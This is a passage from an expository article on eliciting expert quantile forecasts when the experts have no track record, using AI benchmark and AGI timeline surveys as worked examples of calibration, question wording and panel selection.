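# Eliciting quantile forecasts with written reasons from experts who have no track record

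## What a quantile forecast says, and what a missing track record takes away

Expert elicitation means asking people who know a subject to estimate a quantity that nobody can yet measure, and recording their answers as probabilities. Engineers have used it to assess the safety of nuclear reactors, and climate scientists have used it to estimate future sea levels. In AI, the Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's first three surveys, in which 339 computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts took part. For many questions, the panelists give a range of values with probabilities and write down their reasons.

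The practice took shape at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. *How to train your oracle* (Dayé, 2018) traces it to the early 1950s, when logicians and mathematicians there ran experiments on how well groups of experts predict. These experiments led to Delphi, a procedure in which experts answer separately, read a summary of one another's reasons and answer again. Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey devised it for a military problem, according to *The Delphi method*, a section of an OTexts forecasting textbook. *Delphi Assessment* (Sackman, 1974), which RAND itself published, called the conventional form of Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. Nuclear safety studies later used expert judgement on a much larger scale. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 documented every step of its elicitation for outside review, which showed how widely the experts' numbers differed.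 NUREG-1150, a risk assessment of five American nuclear plants, drew on several hundred experts over several years, according to *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026). From the late 1980s, the mathematician Roger Cooke argued that analysts must test experts before relying on their ranges, using questions from the experts' own field whose answers the analysts know or will soon know.

### Reading one forecast

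Suppose an expert forecasts the best score, out of 100, that any AI system will reach on some benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) by the end of next year. Her 5th percentile is 20, her 50th is 45 and her 95th is 80. Each number is a quantile, or percentile, which is a value that the forecaster thinks the outcome will fall below with a stated probability. She thinks there is a 5% chance that the best score will be below 20, a 50% chance that it will be below 45, and a 5% chance that it will be above 80.

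The range between two symmetric quantiles is a central interval. Her 90% interval runs from 20 to 80, with 45% of her probability on each side of the median. The interval extends 35 points above the median and 25 below, so she thinks a large surprise upwards is more likely than an equally large one downwards. She gives a 5% chance to a score above 80, so the 95th percentile is not a ceiling, though people often take it for one. Whether such a score would be 82 or 100 can't be determined from her three numbers.

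Organisers ask for different quantiles. Murphy and colleagues mostly collected the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, which give a 50% interval, and the forecasting platform Metaculus displays the same three. On Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024), a question about a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, the combined forecast of 15 forecasters was 52, 65.7 and 78.5. A 50% interval should miss the outcome half the time, and nobody can work out the 5th and 95th percentiles from it without assuming a shape for the rest of the distribution.

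In a summary of a whole panel, the experts' uncertainty is easy to confuse with their disagreement. Murphy and colleagues asked their panel what share of American work hours generative AI will assist in 2030. The experts' median answers were 9% for the 25th percentile, 18% for the 50th and 28% for the 75th. The middle half of the experts' own 50th-percentile answers ran from 9% to 30%. The range from 9% to 28% reflects how unsure a typical expert is, while the range from 9% to 30% reflects how much the experts disagree about the middle. The two ranges are similar here but need not be, since experts can agree on the middle while each is very unsure, or disagree sharply while each is certain.

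### Why one outcome settles almost nothing

Suppose the benchmark score in the example turns out to be 62. That is inside the expert's 90% interval, but one result is not enough to conclude that she forecasts well. The table shows this forecast alongside nine more from the same invented expert.

| Benchmark | 5th | 50th | 95th | Outcome | In the 90% interval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 45 | 80 | 62 | yes |
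| B | 10 | 18 | 30 | 41 | no, above |
| C | 55 | 70 | 85 | 78 | yes |
| D | 5 | 12 | 25 | 22 | yes |
| E | 30 | 40 | 52 | 67 | no, above |
| F | 60 | 75 | 90 | 88 | yes |
| G | 2 | 6 | 15 | 29 | no, above |
| H | 35 | 50 | 70 | 48 | yes |
| I | 40 | 55 | 68 | 74 | no, above |
| J | 15 | 30 | 55 | 51 | yes |

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fell inside the stated intervals, here six out of ten, or 60%. Calibration means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so 90% intervals should contain about 90% of outcomes. A forecaster is overconfident when the intervals are so narrow that coverage falls below the stated probability.

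A calibrated expert's 90% intervals catch 90% of outcomes, while an overconfident expert's might catch only 60%. The hit on benchmark A therefore favours calibration by only 1.5 to 1. A single miss favours overconfidence by 4 to 1, but a calibrated expert also misses one question in ten. All ten rows together, with six hits and four misses, favour overconfidence by about 22 to 1. A calibrated expert would get six hits or fewer only about 1.3% of the time.

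That calculation treats the ten questions as independent, which overstates how much evidence they provide. One unexpectedly strong model can raise ten benchmark scores in the same month, and four misses are then closer to one piece of evidence against the expert than to four. All four missed outcomes lie above the interval, and nine of the ten outcomes lie above the median, so this expert's ranges are too low as well as too narrow.

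Coverage alone is also easy to game. An expert who answered "0 to 100" every time would catch every outcome, but the forecasts would be useless. Informativeness is how concentrated a forecast is, so a narrow interval is informative even if it is wrong. Anyone judging experts therefore has to consider both informativeness and calibration.

### Three meanings of "no track record"

The phrase covers three different situations, and they leave different checks open.

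Some forecasts are about events that have never happened. The standard example is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, define mainly as systems able to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. In this review for RAND, which language models drafted and human researchers directed and checked, they argue that nobody can evaluate forecasters on their accuracy in predicting AGI, because it is a one-time event that had not occurred when they wrote in early 2026. Most of the older predictions were informal and had vague targets. They cite an analysis of 95 AI timeline predictions by Armstrong and Sotala, who could not tell the experts' forecasts from those of non-experts or from past failures. That result is a reason to be suspicious of expert forecasts, but it doesn't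 measure anyone's coverage.

A good forecasting record on other questions may not carry over to AGI. Sarma and colleagues point out that a forecaster can be well calibrated on whether a model will pass 90% on a named test by a given year but badly calibrated on when machines will match human intelligence. The review finds no empirical basis for weighting AI researchers' knowledge of the field against the forecasting skill of superforecasters (generalists with high accuracy in earlier, mostly geopolitical, forecasting tournaments) on AGI. We therefore can't claim that experts' AGI intervals are calibrated, or that anyone has measured them to be overconfident.

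Forecasts can still be tested indirectly. Lorenz and Fritz describe tests for estimates of quantities that nobody will ever observe, such as the probability that an attacker with given capabilities breaks into a given target. One successful break-in is compatible with an underlying rate of 5% or of 80%. They designed the tests for panels of language models, but the same logic applies to people. Estimates should be accurate and calibrated on similar questions that can be checked, and they should move in the right direction when relevant evidence comes in. An estimator that fails either test can be ruled out. One that passes both may still be wrong about the quantity of interest, so Lorenz and Fritz also look at agreement with other panels and at the quality of the reasoning.

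In other cases the event is ordinary and only the experts are new. Benchmark scores come out all the time, but a professor who has never been asked for a percentile has no forecasting record. On the day of the survey, an organiser can't select or weight her by past accuracy. Nearly everything else is possible, because the organiser can give her test questions or wait for her forecasts to resolve. In late 2025 the panel forecast the best accuracy that AI systems would reach in 2026 on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, and the median expert's answer was 14%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33% by the time the survey was written up, so the final figure could not be lower than that. This was a bad start to the experts' record, but it was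 only one result, and it concerned their medians. An expert with a median of 14% and a 95th percentile of 40% would have had the 33% inside her interval.

The outcome may also come too late to be of use. The panel's spring 2026 survey asked in what year most panelists would agree that AGI exists, assuming this happens before 2100. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the experts' median answers were 2039 for the 25th percentile, 2050 for the 50th and 2065 for the 75th. The median expert gave the condition an 80% probability, so the unconditional chance of AGI is roughly 0.8 × 25% = 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. These figures are rough because they multiply medians that may belong to different people. If the forecast is anywhere near right, it can't be scored until decades after the decisions it was meant to inform, and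 the experts will get no feedback or payment based on results in the meantime.

An organiser can ask the same people a question that resolves sooner. The same survey asked how long a software task AI systems would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The research organisation METR measures a task's length by the time it takes a human expert. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours, from a baseline of 1.5, and before the survey closed METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to its chart at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Organisers can also ask for several dates at once. Murphy and colleagues asked about FrontierMath scores at the end of 2025, 2027 and 2030, so that the earliest answers can be scored while the latest are still forecasts. Forecasting well one year ahead doesn't guarantee forecasting well five years ahead, so the doubt about transfer applies here too.

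All three difficulties apply to a new panel's AGI forecast. Only the experts' lack of a track record applies to the panel's forecast of next year's benchmark score, and they will start to build one when that forecast can be checked in a year.

### Why ask for a range, and for reasons

An organiser who asks for a single number would hear "45" from both the expert in the first example and a colleague of hers whose 90% interval runs from 40 to 50, even though the two differ on how likely a high score is. Suppose a company will need new safeguards if the score passes 70. The colleague puts the chance of that below 5%. The first expert's quantiles imply a chance between 5% and 50%, or about 18% if she spreads her probability evenly between 45 and 80.

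The written reasons, or rationale, matter more when there is no record to consult. Anyone can look up how often it rained on the days when a weather service forecast a 70% chance, but with an expert whom nobody has scored, the rationale is most of what an outsider can examine, though good reasons don't guarantee a good interval. *The rationale shaped hole at the heart of forecasting*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes crowd forecasts for lacking rationales, so that readers can't see the primary sources, the models or the base rates (how often similar things have happened before). Rationales also show where experts disagree. One panelist of Murphy and colleagues looked at the two and a half years since ChatGPT's release and saw no reason to expect rapid progress in the next five years. Another called the last three years of progress "qualitatively immense" and thought that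 highly autonomous systems could follow. They disagree about how much happened over nearly the same period, which their percentiles alone would not have shown.

Very wide intervals can be enough to act on, though they tend to disappoint people who wanted a date or a figure. For worldwide private investment in AI in 2030, the panel's quartiles were $175 billion, $260 billion and $400 billion, a spread of $225 billion. The lowest is a third above the 2024 figure of $130 billion, so a plan that only requires investment to grow has at least a 75% chance of being right on the median expert's numbers. The AGI forecast spans 26 years between its quartiles, but it still implies a risk of about one in five that AGI will arrive before 2039, which a ministry would be accepting if it prepared for nothing before then.

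Sarma and colleagues draw a similar lesson from defence planning, where agencies prepare for contingencies even though they still disagree about how likely those are. They advise planners to use AGI forecasts to lay out scenarios, and to decide in advance which observations would make them rethink their plans, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own.

How much the width matters depends on the decision. If the safeguards in the example are worth buying even at a score of 20, the expert's uncertainty between 20 and 80 hardly matters. If they are worth buying only above 70, the company needs her probability of a score above 70 and should ask her for it directly.

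## Writing the question and choosing the panel

Suppose an organiser asks some experts whether AI will soon be as good at mathematics as mathematicians. One says 90% and another says 10%. They may agree about every model companies will release in the next five years and differ only on what "soon" means, or on whether being good at mathematics includes knowing which theorems are worth proving. Nobody can ever score either answer because the question leaves these terms undefined, and eliciting the intervals carefully afterwards won't fix that.

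### Turning a vague question into a resolvable one

A question is resolvable if somebody can later settle it against the observed outcome, using criteria the organisers fixed in advance. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) writes five or six questions a month for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) and tries to make them resolvable. One of the first was about FrontierMath. Murphy and colleagues print its full text, which makes it a good model for rewriting the question about mathematicians.

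The organiser starts by choosing a quantity that people can observe. FRI chose the highest accuracy that any AI model has achieved on FrontierMath, a set of hundreds of unpublished problems that typically take expert mathematicians hours or days. This narrows the question a lot, because a forecast of accuracy doesn't cover whether a model can come up with problems worth working on, and a model might solve nearly all of the FrontierMath problems without ever doing so.

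The unit is a percentage of problems, so the organiser has to specify which ones. Epoch AI, the research organisation that developed the benchmark, was adding a fourth and harder tier at the time, so FRI counted only Tiers 1 to 3. Otherwise the best score could have dropped without any model getting worse. The dates were 1 January of 2026, 2028 and 2031. "By 2030" could mean the start or the end of the year, which matters because the best FrontierMath score rose from about 1% to 29% in fourteen months. The resolution source was Epoch AI's own reporting, so a company's announcement about its model would not be enough.

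Experts also need to know the current value of what they are forecasting. FRI told them that the best score in April 2025 was 19%, and it later raised any forecast below 19% to that figure, since a record can't fall. A wrong baseline can affect every forecast. For the question on the share of work hours that generative AI assists, FRI gave a baseline of 2%. The economists who produced that figure later revised their paper, and the midpoint of their new range is 4.1%. The panel's median forecast of 18% for 2030 is nine times the old baseline but about four times the new one. An expert who expected ninefold growth would have answered 37% if she had seen the later figure, while one who pictured AI helping with about one work hour in five would have given the same answer.

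FRI also made a mistake in a table of blue-collar jobs, giving the 2024 total as 4,530,000 instead of 4,178,000. The growth rate next to it, 2.67%, was correct, but anyone who calculated growth from the two totals would have got 11%.

The last choice is how to settle the question if the benchmark can't provide a usable score. If Epoch AI changes the existing problems, FRI will pay for a test on the April 2025 version. If nobody has published a score in the year before the resolution date, perhaps because models have passed 90% and people have lost interest in the benchmark, FRI will settle the question with at least three evaluation experts from outside the panel. If a model has trained on the problems, FRI may adjust or discard its score. This contamination rule is the weakest, because an expert who thinks contamination is likely can't tell which score she is forecasting.

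The vague question then becomes something like this:

> What percentage of the FrontierMath problems in Tiers 1 to 3, as they stood in April 2025, will the best AI model have solved by 1 January 2028, according to Epoch AI? The best score in April 2025 was 19%. If Epoch AI has changed the problems, or nobody has published a score during 2027, three evaluation experts from outside the panel will estimate the score on the original set. Please give your 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles.

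Even careful questions can contain words that people interpret differently. FRI asked whether AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematical problems, only one of which had been solved at the time. Experts with high forecasts tended to count any meaningful speed-up of human work as substantial assistance, while those with low forecasts tended to require much more. Some also pointed out that the prize rules require a wait of at least two years after publication, which would make the 2027 and 2030 dates nearly impossible to meet. That wait matters only if the question requires the prize to be awarded, so the organiser must say whether a proof is enough.

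Another question was about how much of their lesson time American schoolchildren would spend with AI tutors. Forecasters read it in opposite ways, so FRI dropped it from the analysis. A small pilot in which people write down their reasons is an easy way to catch this, since the numbers alone may look sensible.

### Scores near the floor and the ceiling

Benchmark scores can't go below 0% or above 100%, and this distorts how people judge distances between them. A rise from 2% to 4% doubles the number of problems the model solves, as does a rise from 10% to 20%, but the first looks trivial next to the second. A rise from 96% to 98% halves the failures. Log-odds put these steps on a more comparable scale. The log-odds of a score *p* are the natural logarithm of its odds, *p*/(1 − *p*).

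| From | To | Percentage points | Step in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 2 | 0.71 |
| 10% | 20% | 10 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 67% | 17 | 0.71 |
| 96% | 98% | 2 | 0.71 |

A hypothetical expert forecasts the best score on a hard new benchmark, giving 1%, 4% and 12% as her 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles.

| Scale | 5th | 50th | 95th | Distance below median | Distance above median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
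| Percent | 1 | 4 | 12 | 3 | 8 |
| Log-odds | −4.60 | −3.18 | −1.99 | 1.42 | 1.19 |

Her interval extends much further above her median than below it in percentage points, but slightly further below it in log-odds. If her median were 50% and the log-odds distances stayed the same, the interval would run from about 20% to 77%, so her forecast is far less precise than it looks from the 11-point range.

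The choice of scale can change whether progress seems to be speeding up. The best FrontierMath score was about 1% in June 2024, 19% in April 2025 and 29% in August 2025. The pace rose from 1.8 to 2.5 percentage points a month, but in log-odds it fell from 0.31 to 0.14 a month. One LEAP panelist noticed jumps of around 5 points every couple of months and expected them to get bigger as scores approached 50%, because benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve. A standard logistic S-curve is a straight line in log-odds, so the panelist could expect bigger jumps without thinking that the underlying progress was accelerating.

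Three data points don't establish a trend on either the percentage or the log-odds scale. Log-odds also put the ceiling at 100%, but if a tenth of a benchmark's problems have wrong answer keys, the real ceiling is about 90%. It is still worth showing experts their forecast on both scales or, when scores are near the top, asking them what share of problems will remain unsolved.

Probabilities have the same two boundaries. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023 about when machines would match people. Analysts then fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's answers by minimising squared differences in probability. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows that this method can turn a respondent's 90% into 99.98%, a change of only ten percentage points that multiplies the odds by 777. Adamczewski recommends measuring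 error with log loss, which penalises such changes heavily.

### "By what year?" or "how likely by then?"

AI Impacts also tested what happens when organisers turn a question round. Half the respondents gave the number of years until a milestone would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The other half gave the probability of reaching it within certain numbers of years. For the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, Adamczewski gives these median answers from the 2023 survey:

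| What the respondents gave | Median answers |
|---|---|
| Years until the probability is 10%, 50%, 90% | 5, 20, 50 years |
| Probability within 10, 20, 40 years | 10%, 30%, 50% |

Respondents who gave years put even odds 20 years away, while those who gave probabilities put them 40 years away. The same pattern appeared for a less ambitious milestone, a machine that can do the job of a retail salesperson. The median probability given for 2043 was 50%, but about 85% of respondents who gave years put the 50% point at 2043 or earlier. Adamczewski reports that asking for probabilities at fixed years systematically produces later forecasts. The survey can't show which format gives more accurate forecasts.

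A change of wording made an even bigger difference. The median forecast for a 50% chance was 70 years among respondents asked about machines that could do any *occupation*, compared with 20 among those asked about every *task*. This gap surprised the researchers because an occupation seems to be a bundle of tasks. But the questions also differed in other ways that could have contributed. Those about occupations began with specific jobs, and only those about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

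Adamczewski says the figures for tasks have since received far more publicity than those for occupations. He combines the two sets and both formats into one estimate, in which the median expert gives a 20% chance that full automation will be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance that it will be by 2103. He would rather people quoted both dates than a single median year.

An organiser who uses only one format won't see the gap between formats. It is safer to split the panel at random, give each half a different format and report both results. If the decision has a date, the probability by that date is the more useful answer.

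### Events that may never happen

Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that machines will never do every task cannot honestly name a date by which machines are 90% likely to do so. In the 2023 survey, the median answer to that question was 50 years and the mean was about 457,000 years. A few people must have entered enormous numbers, which for some of them may have been the only way to answer "never".

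The Forecasting Research Institute avoided the problem in its spring 2026 AGI question by first asking how likely most panelists are to agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and then asking for the year. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Professionals are judged by their 2025 performance, so the target doesn't move if AI tools make them better at their jobs. The RAND review defines AGI as doing most economically valuable work at human level, which is a much lower bar, so dates for the two definitions shouldn't be compared directly.

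A conditional median year means little without the probability that the event happens at all. Suppose one expert gives AGI a 95% chance before 2100 and a conditional median of 2060, and another gives it a 30% chance and a conditional median of 2040. The first expert puts the chance of AGI by 2060 at 0.95 × 50% = 47.5%, while the second can't put it above 30%, even though the second expert's median is 20 years earlier.

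LEAP's experts gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, with a median arrival year of 2050 if it does. Together, these forecasts imply a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so a headline saying that the experts expect AGI by then would misstate this as an even chance. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 50/80 = 62.5%, halfway between the conditional median and the 75th percentile, which is 2065. Linear interpolation therefore puts the unconditional median around 2057.

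### Disputes over wording

LEAP's first survey had a question about the general pace of AI progress up to the end of 2030. Experts read long descriptions of a slow, a moderate and a rapid scenario, then estimated what percentage of LEAP panelists would, in 2030, choose each one as the best match for what had happened. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. In its paper, FRI presented this as the average expert's probability of rapid progress, but readers pointed out that it was a forecast of the share of panelists who would choose that scenario.

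Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario if it happens, and 10% to choose it if it doesn't. Her average expectation for the panel's vote is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%, which is also her best answer under squared error, the rule LEAP uses to score such estimates. But she might instead report the vote she thinks most likely, 10%, or her own probability, 20%. All three numbers come from the same beliefs, and nobody knows which of them the panelists wrote down. One superforecaster who took part has said that he misread the question.

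FRI corrected the text, which now describes the 23% as a share of panelists. Its researchers defended the question because they want to score forecasts. People may well disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but they can still count the panel's votes. The researchers added that asking about the whole panel helps when a member will call progress rapid whatever happens, because he can still predict what his colleagues will say. They also argued that the error had little effect on the paper's main findings, each of which rests on several pieces of evidence.

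These points are reasonable, but they only justify adding a question about the panel's vote. An organiser who wants to know what experts believe should ask them that too. The AGI question also depends on the panel's opinion, but it is clearer because it asks for the probability of a majority, so nobody has to average over possible votes.

A second complaint was that even the slow scenario was too fast. In it, household robots could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes by the end of 2030, though slowly and with occasional human help. One critic put the chance of the capabilities in that scenario below one in a thousand, and argued that calling it "slow" encourages experts to treat it as the minimum. A co-author of the paper, speaking personally, replied that the slow scenario covers anything slower because panelists only choose the best match, and that more scenarios would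 make the survey more tiring. Some panelists even thought the slow scenario was already here. This clarifies what an answer means, but it doesn't show that the label had no effect on the answers. To test that, FRI would have to give some of the panel a second version of the question.

In connection with its 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risk, FRI asked members of the public for the probability of human extinction. The median answer was 5% in one version of the question and one in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower, in another. The second version asked for odds and also gave different examples of probabilities, so we can't tell how much each change contributed to the difference.

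The same co-author thinks this is a problem with measuring very small probabilities and shouldn't count as evidence about question wording in general. The distinction has some merit, since a person who means "practically zero" may write 1% on a form that asks for percentages. But the format also affected larger probabilities in AI Impacts' survey, where respondents gave 30% or 50% for the same 20-year horizon depending on how the question was asked. FRI is also running framing tests within LEAP.

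Background material can also influence answers. The tournament's briefing on AI risk listed seven earlier estimates, four of them exactly 5%. The AI experts' final median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and some readers suspected that the list had anchored them. The superforecasters had the same briefing and their final median was 0.38%, so anchoring can't explain the gap between the groups unless it affected one far more than the other. An organiser can reduce the risk of anchoring by collecting each expert's first answer before showing them anyone else's.

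### Choosing whom to ask

The usual choice is between people who know the subject and people who are good at forecasting. The later section on resolved forecasts discusses which group forecasts AI better. Murphy and colleagues compared LEAP's experts with 60 superforecasters and found no statistically detectable difference in 69% of forecasts. The superforecasters expected less progress than the experts in 26% and more in 4%.

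Some of the differences were large. The median expert thought that autonomous vehicles would provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips in 2030, while the median superforecaster said 8%. The experts thought that AI-discovered drugs would make up 25% of new drug sales in 2040, and the superforecasters said 45%. An organiser who can afford both groups should recruit both and report them separately. Language models are now a third option. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI forecasters equal or beat top humans on traditional questions but remain unproven on other types. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard that uses several AI forecasters to forecast catastrophic risks.

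A larger panel gives a steadier median. If 12 experts were a random sample of their field, the field's true median answer would lie between their third-lowest and third-highest answers about 96% of the time. With 339 experts, it would lie between the 45th and 55th percentiles of their answers about 95% of the time. But if the whole field is too optimistic, a larger panel will only measure that optimism more precisely, not correct it. Organisers should also expect some experts to drop out between waves. The number who completed LEAP's survey fell by 23% between the first wave and the second, and by another 4% in the third.

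LEAP's panel has 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy experts. Recruiting from these four professions produced less variety than one might expect. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of professions, only 32 showed a significant difference at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about 20. The experts disagree a great deal, but mostly within their own profession. FRI's referral scheme may therefore be a better way to get a range of views. FRI asked people to name two colleagues they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with, and invited 172 more people as a result.

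### Who accepts the invitation

Organisers only partly control who is on the panel, because the people they invite decide whether to take part. On FRI's full list, 57 of the 1,640 people from industry (3%) completed a survey, compared with 96 of the 881 from policy (11%).

The people who accepted also differed from those who didn't. Of the experts FRI invited, 14% had ties to Effective Altruism, a movement whose members often work on risks from AI, compared with 28% of those who responded. FRI's definition includes anyone whose work focuses on AI safety, so not all of them would call themselves effective altruists. Staff of the top AI labs made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of respondents. Both groups plausibly have unusual views about AI, which makes these imbalances more worrying than a surplus of, say, North Americans. The 2022 tournament had a similar imbalance: 42% of its experts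 had been to an Effective Altruism meetup, compared with 9% of its superforecasters.

FRI corrected for this with raking, a standard method in opinion polling. It adjusts the weight of each answer until the panel matches the invitation list on age, experience, lab employment and several other traits. If the weighting used only affiliation with Effective Altruism, each affiliated expert would get a weight of 14/28 = 0.5 and everyone else 86/72, or about 1.2. If the affiliated experts forecast 30% on average and the others 20%, a ten-point difference, weighting would move the average by only 1.4 points, from 0.28 × 30% + 0.72 × 20% = 22.8% to 21.4%.

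Unsurprisingly, then, reweighting changed little. Across the first three surveys, the typical change in the experts' median forecast was zero, and the largest was a fall of 0.38 standard deviations of the experts' answers. On a question where that standard deviation is 20 points, the fall would be almost 8 points, so an organiser should check the effect on each important question separately.

Raking can only correct for recorded traits. It counts each lab employee who responded as more than two people, which assumes that those who didn't respond would have given similar answers. That assumption may be wrong, because someone who is sure that AI will change everything within three years may be too busy building it to fill in a survey, and someone who thinks it is all hype may not bother. Several panelists also skip certain questions because they have inside information, so the panel loses the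 answers of the people who know most about those questions.

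## Drawing out intervals that are wide enough

The first percentiles most people give are too close together. In many experiments, people's 90% intervals contained the right answer only 30% to 60% of the time.

### How narrow first intervals are

The classic experiment is in Alpert and Raiffa (1982), *A progress report on the training of probability assessors*. People with no training gave percentiles for quantities they didn't know, and the true values fell outside their ranges so often that the researchers begged them, "For heaven's sake, Spread Those Extreme Fractiles!" (a fractile is a quantile), as Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023) recall in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*. In a classroom version, MIT OpenCourseWare's *Alpert-Raiffa Experiment*, students learn that the median salary of a Boston Red Sox baseball player was $1 million in 1998, then give their 25th and 75th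 percentiles for 2008.

*Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) reviewed early research in which between 20% and 50% of true values fell below people's 1st percentile or above their 99th, when only 2% should have. *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates* (Soll and Klayman, 2004) worked out how wide people's intervals should have been, given how much they knew, and found that some were only 40% that wide. Someone who should have answered 20 to 80 would then answer something like 35 to 59.

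People were much less overconfident when they chose between two possible answers and said how sure they were. An essay co-written by Matthew Mandelkern draws on such results to argue that the evidence for overconfidence in general is weaker than it looks. Even if this argument is right, it doesn't help an organiser who needs intervals.

Recruiting people who know more doesn't solve the problem either. In *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv asked IT professionals and students at a Californian university about both the IT industry and the university, so each group was expert on one subject and new to the other. The experts' intervals were centred closer to the truth, which should have raised their coverage, but they were also narrower, which lowered it. The two effects cancelled out, so experts and novices were about equally overconfident.

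### Why people stop too soon

The most familiar explanation for intervals that are too narrow is anchoring. The expert starts from a best guess, moves away from it in both directions and stops too early. In a demonstration by Tversky and Kahneman, the median estimate was 25 among people who first considered the number 10 and 45 among those who first considered 65. But Block and Harper (1991) pointed out that this only shows the influence of a number somebody else supplies, not that people anchor on their own best guess when they produce a range.

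An expert may also consider too few outcomes, since people can only keep a few in mind at once. Suppose she imagines *n* outcomes, each a random draw from her own full distribution, and reports the lowest and highest as her range. On average, this range will contain (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1) of her probability. Three outcomes give 50%, five give 67%, and she would need nineteen to reach 90%, which is more than almost anyone thinks through for a benchmark question.

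Experts may also give intervals that are too narrow because they want to be informative. A professor who tells a journalist that AI will match human mathematicians "between 2027 and 2110" may be well calibrated, but she sounds as if she knows nothing. In conversation, people often prefer a precise answer that is slightly wrong to a vague one that is right. Ferretti, Guney and colleagues (2016), in *Testing best practices to reduce the overconfidence bias in multi-criteria decision analysis*, list all three explanations and consider the evidence for each weak.

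Soll and Palley's experiments suggest, more specifically, that people don't widen their distributions enough to allow for their own ignorance, even when they are aware of it. Participants estimated, for example, how long a randomly chosen worker in Philadelphia takes to get to work, for which census data give the real distribution. They were unsure both because commutes differ from person to person and because they didn't know exactly how commutes are distributed. Their distributions were about as spread out as the real ones, which is only wide enough to cover the differences between commuters.

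An expert can easily make the same mistake with a benchmark. Suppose yearly gains on similar benchmarks have a standard deviation of 8 points, and her uncertainty about the average gain has a standard deviation of 12. If both follow a bell curve (a normal distribution), her total standard deviation is √(8² + 12²) ≈ 14.4, and her 90% interval should extend 24 points either side of her median. If she allows only for the differences between benchmarks, it will extend 13 points and have a 64% chance of containing the outcome.

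Inconsistent interval widths also lower coverage. Suppose an expert's 90% intervals have the right width on average, but half are 50% too narrow and half are 50% too wide. The narrow ones will contain 59% of outcomes and the wide ones 99%, for an average of 79%. Soll and Klayman found that such variation explains some of the overconfidence, but most of it comes from intervals that are too narrow on average.

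### Fixed percentiles, starting with the extremes

In the most common format, the organiser fixes the probabilities and the expert supplies the values. For a 90% interval on a benchmark score, the steps are:

1. Name a score so low that you see only a 5% chance of the outcome being below it.
2. Name a score so high that you see only a 5% chance of the outcome being above it.
3. Name the score that the outcome is equally likely to be above or below.

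Asking for the extremes first can help avoid anchoring on the median, and asking about them separately makes the expert look for reasons for a low score and then separately for a high one. In a comparison that Mandelkern's essay cites, 80% intervals given as a single range contained the true value 39% of the time, while those given as separate 10th and 90th percentiles contained it 57% of the time. The two formats are logically equivalent, so this is a big improvement for a change of wording, though both figures should have been 80%.

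The case for asking for the extremes first is weaker. Ferretti and colleagues had 110 students in Turin answer ten questions, such as the area of Italy, with a €100 prize for the most accurate. All the students first gave the lowest and highest values they considered possible, yet about half the true values fell outside their 90% ranges. The researchers had already excluded 107 answers whose whole range was too high or too low by more than a factor of three. Counting those as misses raises the share to about 56%. Starting with the extremes adds no work, but it is clearly not enough to make the ranges wide enough.

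### Letting the expert state her confidence

People often have less confidence in their own intervals than the stated level. *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates* describes an experiment by Teigen and Jørgensen in which participants gave 90% intervals for quantities such as the population of Spain. When they later estimated how often such intervals would contain the true value, they said about 50%, which is close to the rate other experiments have found. People may be better at judging how likely a given range is to contain the true value than at producing a range for a given confidence level.

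Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, built a format around this, in which the expert chooses her own range and then rates it:

1. Realistically, how low could the score be?
2. Realistically, how high could it be?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you that the score will be between your lowest and highest values?

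Speirs-Bridge and colleagues ran three studies, two with epidemiologists and public health experts (21 and 24 people) on rates of infectious disease, and one with 34 ecologists and biologists on populations of marine invertebrates. Across the three studies, 80% intervals from the four-step format contained 68.1% of the true values, 11.9 percentage points too few. That is much better than in earlier research, but the earlier research involved different people and different questions. The second and third studies allow a fairer comparison because they also tested a format that asks for a best guess and two limits at a fixed confidence level. Compared with that format, the four-step format reduced overconfidence by 0.61 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 1.18, so the true benefit could be large or close to nothing.

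Since each expert chooses her own confidence level, the organiser has to convert the ranges to a common one before comparing them. The simplest method is to stretch each side of the range in proportion:

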